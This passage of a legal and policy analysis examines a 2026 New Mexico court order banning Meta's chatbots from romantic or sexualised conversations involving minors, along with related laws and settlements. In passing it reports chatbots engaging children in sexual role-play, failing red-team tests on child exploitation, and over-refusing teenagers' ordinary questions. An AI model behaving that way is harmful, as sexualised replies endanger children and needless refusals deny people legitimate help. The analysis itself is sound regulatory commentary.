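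Judge Biedscheid could use evidence from both phases, including Damon McCoy's testimony to the jury about a red-team report in which a Meta chatbot failed two-thirds of its tests on child sexual exploitation. He cited McCoy on autoplay and endless scroll but not on chatbots. Perhaps he wanted to avoid the dispute over whether Meta ever launched that product, or thought the point needed little proof. The judgment is therefore good authority that the danger is real, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

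It is also hard to tell who proposed the prohibitions. Biedscheid wrote that he was adopting Meta's proposals on age checks and many of the state's on disclosure, but he didn't attribute the chatbot terms to either side. KVIA, a television station in El Paso, reported that the state's proposed injunction included a ban on autoplay, a bar on encrypted messages for minors and a requirement that every child's account be linked to a guardian's. The state later counted the chatbot ban among its main gains, so it presumably asked for something similar. Biedscheid didn't describe any alternative Meta may have offered, and his irritation with Meta's position is the only sign of what that position was.

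### "Exasperated surprise"

Biedscheid's irritation shows in paragraph 157. Meta had spent much of both phases showing that teenagers work hard to get round its age checks and other safety tools. This helped Meta's case, because a company looks less responsible for a failure if children lied and looked for gaps to cause it. But on chatbots, Biedscheid wrote, Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others were not using them "as instructed and intended".

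Meta's two positions are hard to reconcile, because if it knows that teenagers test every limit on Instagram, it should expect them to test the limits of a chatbot there too.

Biedscheid concluded that it was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that people would use chatbots mischievously or maliciously, in ways that harm themselves or others. In spring 2025, Meta's spokesman had defended the company by calling The Wall Street Journal's test conversations "manufactured". Under the judge's reasoning, that defence fails even if a user had to manipulate the chatbot, because Meta should have planned for manipulation.

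The phrase "reasonably expected" also matters legally, because New Mexico law lets a judge act against a harm that hasn't happened yet only if the harm is highly probable. Biedscheid set out that rule earlier in the judgment and found that the harm from Meta's engagement features met it. He never used the words "highly probable" about chatbots, and he cited no evidence in the three paragraphs that lead to the prohibitions. Meta's lawyers could raise this on appeal, although the state could respond with Levine's testimony from elsewhere in the judgment.

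Biedscheid treated the problem as misuse by users, but the Journal had found that chatbots sometimes steered conversations towards sex themselves, and Meta's written standards permitted romantic replies to children until August 2025. The judge didn't mention those standards, which he didn't need for an injunction. Omitting them makes Meta look careless, although other evidence suggests that it acted deliberately.

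The judge also made no finding about Zuckerberg's decisions in 2024, although paragraph 158 had good support in the state's January filing. The filing included Nick Clegg's warning that sexual interaction could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

### The two prohibitions

Under paragraph 159, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults in the state from having any chatbot interaction that "simulates or discusses" a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18. Biedscheid banned whole categories of conversation, so the German broadcaster DW understated these requirements when it summarised them as "oversight of AI chatbots".

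The ban for minors is much stricter than the limit Zuckerberg reportedly favoured in February 2024, which covered explicit talk with at least the younger teens. It applies to everyone under 18 and prohibits declarations of love as well as sexual talk. The version of Meta AI that Meta built for teenagers in spring 2025, which allowed talk of kissing but nothing further, would violate the ban.

The ban for adults covers the under-age romantic companions that Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis objected to in January 2024. It applies to the conversation itself, no matter who created the character.

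Biedscheid did not order Meta to let parents turn off its chatbots, a control that Meta's employees said they had "pushed hard" for. He could have done so, since elsewhere in the judgment he made several settings on teenagers' accounts depend on a parent's consent. For chatbots, he relied entirely on Meta to control what they say.

Meta can "prohibit" something by writing a rule, but to "prevent" it, the company has to make sure it doesn't happen. An order that only required a prohibition would have changed very little because, by Andy Stone's account, Meta's policies had banned the sexualisation of children all along, including in the months when reporters were getting its chatbots to do it.

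Biedscheid didn't define "romantic" or "sexualized", and some cases are unclear. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot how to tell a classmate he likes her is talking about romance, but presumably isn't having a romantic interaction with the chatbot. The answer is less clear if he asks it to play the classmate so that he can practise.

The word "discusses" is the problem for adults. Read literally, it would stop a woman from telling Meta AI about abuse she suffered as a child, or a father from asking what to do about a groomer's messages to his son. Biedscheid can't have meant that, but fear of penalties gives Meta a reason to block too much, and Common Sense Media had already found Meta AI refusing to answer teenagers' ordinary questions about growing up.

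### Complying without knowing who is a child

Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents" but explained that he could order little of it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal law, generally requires services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, announced in early 2026 that it would in some cases overlook the collection of data to determine a user's age. But that policy gives companies no rights, and the agency can reverse it. Biedscheid concluded that he could not order Meta to ask children for personal data or track them passively, even to check their ages.

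The judge found the state's proposals for the youngest users unworkable, including one that would have required them to appear before a judge to establish their age. He adopted Meta's own proposals instead, but called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must keep improving its age estimates and try to build a model within two years that detects children under 13. It must also ask suspected under-13s for proof of age and mark their accounts for deletion if they provide none within 30 days. When Meta believes that a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as under 18 until the user proves otherwise. This last rule strengthens the chatbot ban the most, because these users get the child's version.

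In an August briefing for state legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice listed "rigorous age verification" first among the reforms won. In a more accurate note at the bottom of the same page, the department acknowledged that the court stopped short of hard age verification.

Meta must also look for people who have revealed their real age in "profiles, images, posts, and comments". Biedscheid did not include conversations with chatbots in that list. If a 14-year-old whose account says she is 19 tells a chatbot that she is in ninth grade, she has given Meta clear evidence of her age, but the rules on age checks don't require the company to use it. The chatbot ban arguably does, since Meta can't prevent romantic conversations with minors if it disregards what they tell its chatbots about their age.

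Biedscheid also worded the chatbot ban more strictly than some other parts of the order. His ban on night-time notifications covers "known or estimated" accounts of under-18s, so Meta complies if it acts on its best estimate. The chatbot ban covers users under 18 without that qualification, so if it is read literally, Meta breaks it every time a child with a convincing adult account gets a flirtatious reply.

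Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* reported that, before the bench trial, Meta's lawyers had argued that the company could not "guarantee the perfection the State demands", and that this made it impractical to operate in New Mexico at all. The complaint is fair given the order's wording. But a judge who has just described the available age checks as insufficient is unlikely to punish Meta for one child they missed, though he might well punish a pattern of such failures.

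The cheapest way for Meta to comply is to rely on its age estimates and give users it identifies as teenagers a chatbot that won't flirt. This wouldn't protect children it mistakes for adults. Meta could instead turn off romantic role-play for everyone in New Mexico, which would satisfy the ban on romance with minors regardless of users' real ages but would also deprive adults of something lawful.

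Or Meta could offer romantic chats only to adults who prove their age. Biedscheid noted that people near 18 can usually prove it with little effort. This would put the burden on the people best able to carry it, and no child would have to hand over any data. It looks like the best of these options, though many adults would rather give up the chatbot than show Meta a passport. Biedscheid didn't require Meta to choose any of these options.

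The ban on simulating romance with a minor depends less on age checks, because it concerns the age of a character in the story. A filter can easily catch a character that introduces itself as a high-school student, but one with no stated age that the user gradually makes younger will be harder to catch.

### New Mexico, but not WhatsApp

The prohibitions cover only users in New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler reported that Meta could probably identify them by IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection, and that this method "works reasonably well enough". A teenager could get round this with software that makes the connection appear to come from another state.

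Meta may find it simpler to apply the same rules everywhere. Its lawyers had told the court that separate apps for New Mexico made no economic or engineering sense. Steven Perfrement, a lawyer for the state, later told legislators that it was difficult for Meta to "geographically gate on a micro basis", according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for 17B*. But Meta could block one kind of reply in one state without a separate app, so users elsewhere may not benefit.

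A larger gap is that Biedscheid's abatement orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp. He reasoned that WhatsApp doesn't recommend strangers or harmful content to teenagers. That makes sense for predators but not for chatbots, because Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and a child can find it without a recommendation algorithm. On a plain reading, a 14-year-old in Albuquerque could have a conversation on WhatsApp that the order protects them from on Instagram, and Meta would not be violating the order.

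The state could reply that paragraph 159 covers "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" without naming an app. But Biedscheid explicitly excluded WhatsApp and never mentioned Meta AI's separate app. This was most likely an oversight, since he seems to have been thinking of strangers when he excluded WhatsApp and to have considered chatbots separately.

### Five years without a monitor

Meta's duties last five years. It must report its progress to the court and the state by 30 June and 31 December each year, and file the reports in the case to ensure transparency.

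The state had also asked for an independent child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because he found the state's account of what the monitor would check and by what standard "extremely vague". He kept the option of appointing one later for a particular requirement that keeps causing disputes. For now, the state has to check Meta's compliance itself or ask another agency to do it, and go back to court if Meta falls short.

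Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, welcomed the court's involvement, telling Huamani and Schuettler that there would now be someone "in an official capacity checking the homework of these companies". Biedscheid required Meta to improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years. But he set no measurable target for chatbots and didn't require Meta to disclose red-team results or the share of teenagers' chats that turn romantic.

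Either of those figures, published twice a year, would be more useful than a paragraph from Meta confirming that it has safeguards. Without the figures, the state's investigators may have to open an account posing as a 13-year-old, as reporters did in 2025.

### The factory

The court could impose all this because it found a public nuisance. Biedscheid explained this with an analogy from Meta. Meta argued that if a factory pollutes the air, a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the existing harm, but it may not demolish the factory, interfere with what it makes, or charge the owner for illnesses the smoke didn't cause.

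Biedscheid agreed and applied the analogy to Meta. In it, Meta's platforms are the factory, posts and advertisements are the products, and the pollution is psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. The nuisance is public because the harm spreads beyond the app to families, schools, hospitals and the police. Other companies contribute to the harm and New Mexico's teenagers have other troubles, but he held that neither fact excuses Meta from cleaning up its own share. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, likened the result to a Superfund site, the American term for polluted land that those responsible must pay to clean up.

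The analogy to a polluting factory fits chatbots badly. On Instagram, other people write the posts, and the judge could blame Meta's design for the damage. When a companion flirts with a child, the reply is both the product and the pollution, so Meta can't stop the pollution without changing the product.

Biedscheid's evidence of public harm also has little to do with chatbots. In one important analysis, the health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Ward used a survey from 2023, and Meta did not launch its first characters until late September of that year. No finding connects a chatbot to a crowded emergency room or a disrupted classroom. The chatbot prohibitions depend on the wider nuisance, and would probably have been hard to win in a case about chatbots alone.

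### The fund and the refusals

The state asked for $3.7 billion on the first day of the bench trial (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). By June it was asking for $953 million (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's $375 million penalty. He cut the state's plan from 15 years to five, reduced the amount to account for other companies' share of the harm, and declined to include money for new hospitals or clinics. About three-quarters of the fund, $420 million, goes to treatment, and no part of the fund is specific to chatbots.

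The judge limited teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram and banned most notifications at night and during school. But he refused to restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, order changes to Meta's algorithms, or end encryption on Facebook. His main reason for leaving autoplay, infinite scroll and the algorithms alone was that they determine how Meta presents other people's content, which Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech may shield. He also worried about handicapping Meta while its rivals carried on as before. Attorney General Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do for children, States Newsroom reported.

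The chatbot ban looks bold next to these refusals. Biedscheid refused to change the order in which Meta shows teenagers other people's posts, but he barred its chatbots from discussing certain topics. He also didn't worry that teenagers would move to a rival's companion app. The difference is easy to defend if a chatbot's words are Meta's own, but he never discussed whether they are.

### Section 230 and the words Meta's model writes

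New Mexico's appeals court uses a three-part test for a Section 230 defence. The defence fails unless the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information comes from another provider.

Biedscheid found no binding case close enough, so he looked at rulings from elsewhere. Nevada's supreme court had allowed a claim that TikTok deliberately designed its app to keep young people on it. A federal appeals court had allowed a claim against Snapchat over a speed filter and a reward system that encouraged dangerous behaviour. Another federal appeals court had held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expression when it promoted a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it. Biedscheid concluded that New Mexico's claim was likewise about Meta's designs and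 features, not other people's posts, and that Section 230 therefore did not bar it.

The New Mexico Department of Justice called this the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence. Other courts don't have to follow it, since it comes from a trial judge.

The reasoning applies well to notifications and like counts, because the problem with a notification at three in the morning doesn't depend on what a post says. It applies less easily to a chatbot that tells a child it loves her. That complaint is about what the chatbot wrote, so a court would struggle to treat it as a complaint about design alone.

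Meta should still lose, but on the third part of the test. Its own model generated the reply, and Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Meta could argue that the model was trained on other people's writing and was responding to a user's request. This argument has some merit, but a user who types one suggestive sentence hasn't written the 20 messages that come back. Meta's argument would be strongest for a user-made character whose public description is itself sexual. The TikTok ruling on the blackout challenge helps the state, because if choosing someone else's video counts as a company's own expression, writing a new sentence surely does too.

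So Biedscheid probably reached the right result on chatbots, but for a reason he didn't give. An appeals court could accept everything he wrote about Section 230 and still have to decide the chatbot question itself.

The First Amendment may cause the state more trouble. Its argument that a chatbot's words are Meta's own makes it easier for Meta to claim them as protected speech, although it is disputed whether a model's output is anyone's speech. Biedscheid wrote that his decision did not seek to "enjoin specific advertising or content", and two bans on kinds of conversation are hard to reconcile with that. Meta would get little sympathy for defending sexual conversation with children. It would have a stronger case on nonsexual romance with a 17-year-old, and a stronger one still on adults who merely "discuss" the subject.

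### The appeal

Meta said it would appeal. In mid-August its lawyers asked Biedscheid to let it post a $1.8 billion bond, nearly twice the $942 million total it owed, to stop the state from collecting during the appeal. Searchlight New Mexico reported that Meta had not filed the appeal by 26 August. The usual 30-day deadline ran out in early September.

That same day Meta announced a settlement with 52 other attorneys general, worth up to $18 billion over ten years. The terms Meta (2026) published include time limits, a nighttime block on its apps and hidden like counts, but nothing on chatbots. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Gioino (2026) reports that Torrez said he had hoped a national deal would include New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The settlement therefore gives teenagers in the other states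 no such ban, and an appeal could overturn New Mexico's.

In a different New Mexico case, another judge, Francis Mathew, imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October 2026 for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

The latest confirmed news of the chatbot order is from late August, when an appeal had been announced and a bond requested. Whether the order is in force in December 2026 depends on what happened next. Biedscheid ruled that the five years stop running during an appeal if Meta pays a bond, but he didn't specify whether Meta must obey the prohibitions during that time. It probably doesn't have to, because he defined the five years as the period in which Meta must comply. If Meta had to comply throughout the appeal and then for the rest of the five years, it would have little reason to want the period paused.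 If no bond is in place, the five years have been running since 6 August, and Meta's first report is due on 31 December 2026.

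## August 2025 to December 2026: changes to Meta's chatbots and to the law

The New Mexico order applies only in that state. For teenagers elsewhere, the limits on Meta's chatbots since August 2025 have come mostly from Meta, which acted faster than legislators.

### New training and a film standard

In August 2025, Meta deleted the passage in its content standards that allowed romantic conversations with children, and began training its models not to engage with teenagers on romance or self-harm. The retraining helped only users Meta believed were under 18. Common Sense Media's testers still got harmful replies in September, but the retraining's effect on flirting is unknown.

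In October 2025 Meta announced a broader content rule. Mosseri and Wang wrote that Meta's AIs should not give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and over. Meta had begun applying the rule in English in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta added to the announcement that the association had not worked on the settings and was not endorsing them.

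Films are an odd standard for companions. Many films for 13-year-olds are love stories, so a chatbot could declare its love to a child without saying anything out of place in one. But a companion speaks directly to the child, while a film's audience watches other people fall in love. A separate rule kept romance away from teenagers by limiting them to a small group of characters on subjects like sports and hobbies. No independent test of the film standard or the character rule is known.

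The same announcement described the planned parental controls, which would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters, block individual characters, and see the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters and the assistant. Meta planned to release these controls on Instagram "early next year" in the same four countries. Parents could already limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

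Mosseri and Wang gave parents' worries as the reason. They didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots five weeks earlier.

### The pause

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to AI characters in all its apps "in the coming weeks". The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those whom Meta's age prediction marked as likely teenagers. Because it removed access, it didn't depend on a model refusing requests or on parents finding the right setting.

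Meta was building a new version of the characters for both adults and teenagers, and spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that it would pause teenagers' access "rather than building the parental controls twice". This explanation covers why Meta didn't want to build controls for the old characters, but not why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime, since Meta had let them use characters without an off switch for more than two years.

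When Meta announced the decision, the New Mexico trial was ten days away. The 2024 messages became public three days later. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* discussed the decision alongside the earlier reports of sexual conversations with minors. Pressure from the courts and the press is the likelier reason, or at least a large part of it, though no document shows what Meta's managers were thinking.

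If Vogel's account is right, parents probably never got to use the off switch for the old characters. Meta announced the switch in October but withdrew the characters before building it.

*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that the characters are supposed to stick to education, sport and hobbies when they return. Meta had listed the same subjects in October 2025, so the content limits may be no stricter than they were for the characters it withdrew, and the improvement would be the parental controls.

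There is no confirmed report that access had returned by December 2026, and no known independent test of the pause. A tester could do a basic check in minutes by opening an account with a 14-year-old's birth date and looking for a character. A harder but more useful test would be to open an account with an adult's birth date, use it as a 14-year-old would, and time how long Meta's age prediction takes to flag the user as a minor.

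### Changes to the assistant

Meta kept its assistant available to teenagers, with what it called age-appropriate protections. This left a sizeable gap, because the assistant had also joined in sexual role-play in The Wall Street Journal's tests.

Later changes to the assistant mostly gave parents more information. In July 2026, Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). That could save lives, but an alert goes out only if Meta's system detects the danger, and Common Sense Media had found in 2025 that the assistant usually failed to respond properly to such conversations. A teenager who knows that a parent may be alerted might also stop talking about suicidal thoughts, to the chatbot or anyone else. Meta could measure whether the alerts work well enough to outweigh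 this risk, but no outside test is known.

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended supervision of the assistant worldwide, including to Japan, according to *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), a report by the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE. Parents see topics but not conversations, as Hutchinson reported, which protects teenagers' privacy but makes romantic conversations hard to detect. A topic like "relationships" could mean that the child asked how to talk to a classmate or spent the evening with a simulated boyfriend.

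### The switch that staff wanted

In March 2024 Meta employees wrote that they had pushed for "parental controls to turn GenAI off". The pause came 22 months later. For characters, it went further than the employees' request, because every user Meta recognised as a teenager lost access, whatever their parents did.

The request still seems to be unmet for the assistant. The Associated Press noted that the off switch announced in October 2025 didn't cover it. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the October 2026 tools as letting parents monitor and restrict what teenagers do in the Meta AI app. "Restrict" could mean a time limit, a block on some subjects or a full off switch. Meta had defended the assistant's availability by saying it offers "helpful information and educational opportunities", and isn't known to have changed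 its position.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping the assistant on by default but a weak one for denying parents the choice, because parents who turn it off can still let their child look things up elsewhere.

The pause is also voluntary, and Meta called it temporary. The company can end it without permission, except where a law or court order prevents it.

### Letters and an inquiry

Attorneys general were the first to react, and 44 of them wrote to twelve AI companies on 25 August 2025, less than two weeks after Reuters revealed the content standards. The companies included Meta, OpenAI, Google and the maker of the companion app Replika. The Illinois Attorney General's announcement, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL LEADS 44 STATES* (2025), accused Meta in its headline of approving sexualised role-play with children as young as eight. This accusation went slightly further than the reported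 document, which allowed romantic talk with children and, in one example, praise of an eight-year-old's attractiveness.

Later in 2025, a second coalition of attorneys general wrote about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, as the Illinois Attorney General recalled in 2026. Bonifield's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI* reports that the attorneys general warned that chatbots might already be breaking state laws.

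A letter isn't legally binding, so its force comes from the consumer protection laws behind it. New Mexico has shown that a jury will apply one of those laws to Meta. But because such laws mostly punish deception, a company that openly offered romantic chatbots to 13-year-olds would be harder to hold liable than one that hid it, which is strange if the romance is what harms the child.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about the negative effects of chatbots used by children and teenagers, Axios reported. Meta and Instagram were two of the seven. The agency issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it require companies to answer questions for a study. It can go to court if a company refuses to answer, but the study doesn't itself prohibit any conduct. Meta's answers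 in 2025, if truthful, might have covered some of the same ground as the records its lawyers were resisting in Santa Fe at the time. The commission isn't known to have published any findings.

### California's rules and New York's ban

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

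None of this would have forbidden the "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta's employees discussed in March 2024. Under SB 243, a chatbot may tell a 14-year-old that it loves her, as long as it avoids explicit material and interrupts the conversation every three hours to remind her that it is software. The law is therefore close to the position attributed to Zuckerberg in February 2024, which was to block explicit content and allow anything milder. It also doesn't require a way to turn the chatbot off.

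On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred offering minors any AI companion foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit exchanges. He feared the bill could amount to banning minors from such tools altogether.

In June 2026 New York's legislature unanimously passed a ban, S 9051, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, five times the maximum under New Mexico's consumer law. If a New York court counted violations by the number of teenagers, as the Santa Fe jury did, a company could owe up to $937.5 million for 37,500 teenagers. The legislature's vote is the last confirmed step. The bill still needed the governor's approval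 to become law in the usual way, so it may not be in force.

New York's rule would have banned Meta's romance project for teenagers, but it would not have applied to the chatbots Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis objected to in January 2024, because those played child characters for adult users.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the best-known proposal for a federal ban, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would prohibit AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and set fines of up to $100,000. Later bills were milder. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).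 A bill that Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The table compares how these measures and the New Mexico order address the three disputes in the 2024 messages. In the last column, "companions" means the kind of characters Meta marketed as companions. How a measure would treat a general assistant depends on that measure's definitions.

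| Measure | Last confirmed step | Romance chatbots for under-18s | Under-age characters for adult users | No off switch for companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Allowed unless explicit | Not covered | Allowed |
| New York S 9051 | Legislature passed it in June 2026 | Forbidden | Not covered | Irrelevant, since minors get no companions |
| GUARD Act | Senators introduced it in October 2025 | Forbidden | Not covered | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
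| SAFE KIDS Act | Senators introduced it in June 2026 | Unclear | Apparently not covered | Perhaps forbidden |
| Kim–Husted bill | Senators introduced it in July 2026 | Forbidden | Apparently not covered | Perhaps forbidden |
| New Mexico order | Judge issued it in August 2026; Meta said it would appeal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the New Mexico order clearly covers romance between adults and under-age AI characters, which Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed. Legislators have written about children as users and mostly overlooked this kind of romance. No measure in the table clearly forbids Meta from leaving parents without a way to turn the assistant off, which is the conduct the evidence most directly attributes to Zuckerberg.

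The House passed a children's online safety package by a large majority on 29 June 2026, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Neither set of bills is known to have become law.

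States have filled the gap (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors*, 2026), but Congress could undo their work. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Depending on its exceptions, such a bill might override SB 243 and New York's ban. The New Mexico order has a better chance of surviving because Biedscheid based it on public nuisance, a doctrine much older than AI. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media had told Axios in 2025 that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then overriding the states was a "nonstarter".

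### Ban the product or control it?

One argument for a ban is that companies design companions to seem like a person and keep the conversation going, so a filter for explicit words won't stop a 13-year-old from becoming attached to one. A ban also protects children whose parents never open the settings. And courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as "romantic", a word that Biedscheid left undefined.

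In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media: age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, useful parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states could create a patchwork of rules that are hard for companies to follow and don't protect children much.

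Ambrose worries about cutting children off from beneficial tools. This is a strong objection to banning an assistant that explains algebra, but a much weaker one to banning a character that plays a boyfriend. A ban on companions would take away the comfort some lonely teenagers get from them. But Meta withdrew its characters from teenagers worldwide within weeks, so banning them is at least practical for Meta.

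The harder problem is distinguishing a companion from an assistant. Meta AI is an assistant, yet the Journal's reporters got it to do what the characters did. A narrow ban on companions would miss it, while a ban broad enough to include it would also take away help with algebra. A rule that bars any product from conducting a romance with a child, whatever the company calls the product, fits the evidence better. The New Mexico order and the Kim–Husted bill take this approach. Enforcing such a rule requires checking what the chatbot writes, which is harder than checking whether a product is available.

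A company can refuse to offer parental controls for years if the law does not require them. Meta, for example, refused to add an off switch in 2024. Legislators who prefer parental controls to bans therefore have to require the controls.

Free speech law may make it harder for states to restrict romantic chatbot conversations than sexually explicit ones. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it let Texas require pornographic websites to check their users' ages. States therefore have much more power to restrict children's access to sexually explicit material than to other material. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it misses her, the message isn't sexually explicit, so a company could argue that *Brown* protects it.

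Whether the argument works depends partly on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a 2025 case against the companion company Character.AI, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined at an early stage to hold that it was. A state can also argue that it is regulating how a product interacts with a child, much as it might forbid a toy that asks for the child's address. That seems right for rules against romance, where the harm comes from the simulated relationship rather than any idea the chatbot conveys. It is less convincing for rules about which subjects a chatbot may discuss. Requiring an off switch for parents raises fewer problems than either kind of rule, because the parent makes the choice and the government forbids no conversation.

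All these rules depend on a company knowing which users are children, and the wording of the law determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. SB 243 protects users whom the company knows to be minors, which gives the company a reason not to check ages too closely. A strict rule like New Mexico's penalizes mistakes, which gives the company a reason to ask adults for identification. The GUARD Act would require companies to verify the age of all users, the great majority of whom are adults.

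Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that app stores must give developers users' verified ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. Checking age once per phone would be less intrusive than checking it in every app, but it would shift the work, and some of the blame, to Apple and Google. It wouldn't help when a child uses a parent's phone or opens a chatbot on the web, where Meta also offers AI Studio's characters.

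Meta also argued there that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. Far more American teenagers already use ChatGPT than Meta AI. That favours laws that bind every company over orders against a single one, but it doesn't justify Meta keeping a bad product.

### The trial in Oakland

Chatbots almost certainly played no part in the states' federal trial against Meta, which opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The 2023 suit alleged that Meta had collected data from children under 13, designed its platforms to drive excessive use, and lied about their safety, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Axios reported in November 2025 that chatbots were "not an official part" of the California addiction cases and that readers shouldn't expect evidence about them.

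In July the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, denied all five of Meta's motions to restrict what evidence the states could introduce, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026). She wrote that one of the motions would have excluded evidence of Meta's internal decision-making and would "effectively disembowel the case". The states could have introduced records like the 2024 messages if the trial had been about chatbots.

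California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying their claims as a test for the other states. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that the settlement came in the second week of the trial. The trial therefore produced no verdict, and the judge approved the agreement by the next day.

Some of its terms could still affect chatbots. Meta promised to improve its technology for finding 13- to 17-year-olds who give an adult's birth date, which would also help its chatbot guardrails. It accepted a ban on misleading statements about its safety features, which might cover claims about its AI. The states also won an independent auditor with broad access to information, something Biedscheid had refused New Mexico.

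Meta excluded direct messages from the two-hour daily limit and the block between midnight and 6am, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. This exception may matter a good deal if the AI characters return, because Instagram users talk to them in direct messages too. Unless Meta treats those chats differently, a teenager whom the settlement keeps off the Instagram feed at 2am could spend the night talking to a companion. The cap that parents could already set in 2025 counted time spent talking to AIs, so Meta knows how to include it.

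New Mexico is the only state known to have won a court order on Meta's chatbots, but others may try. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).
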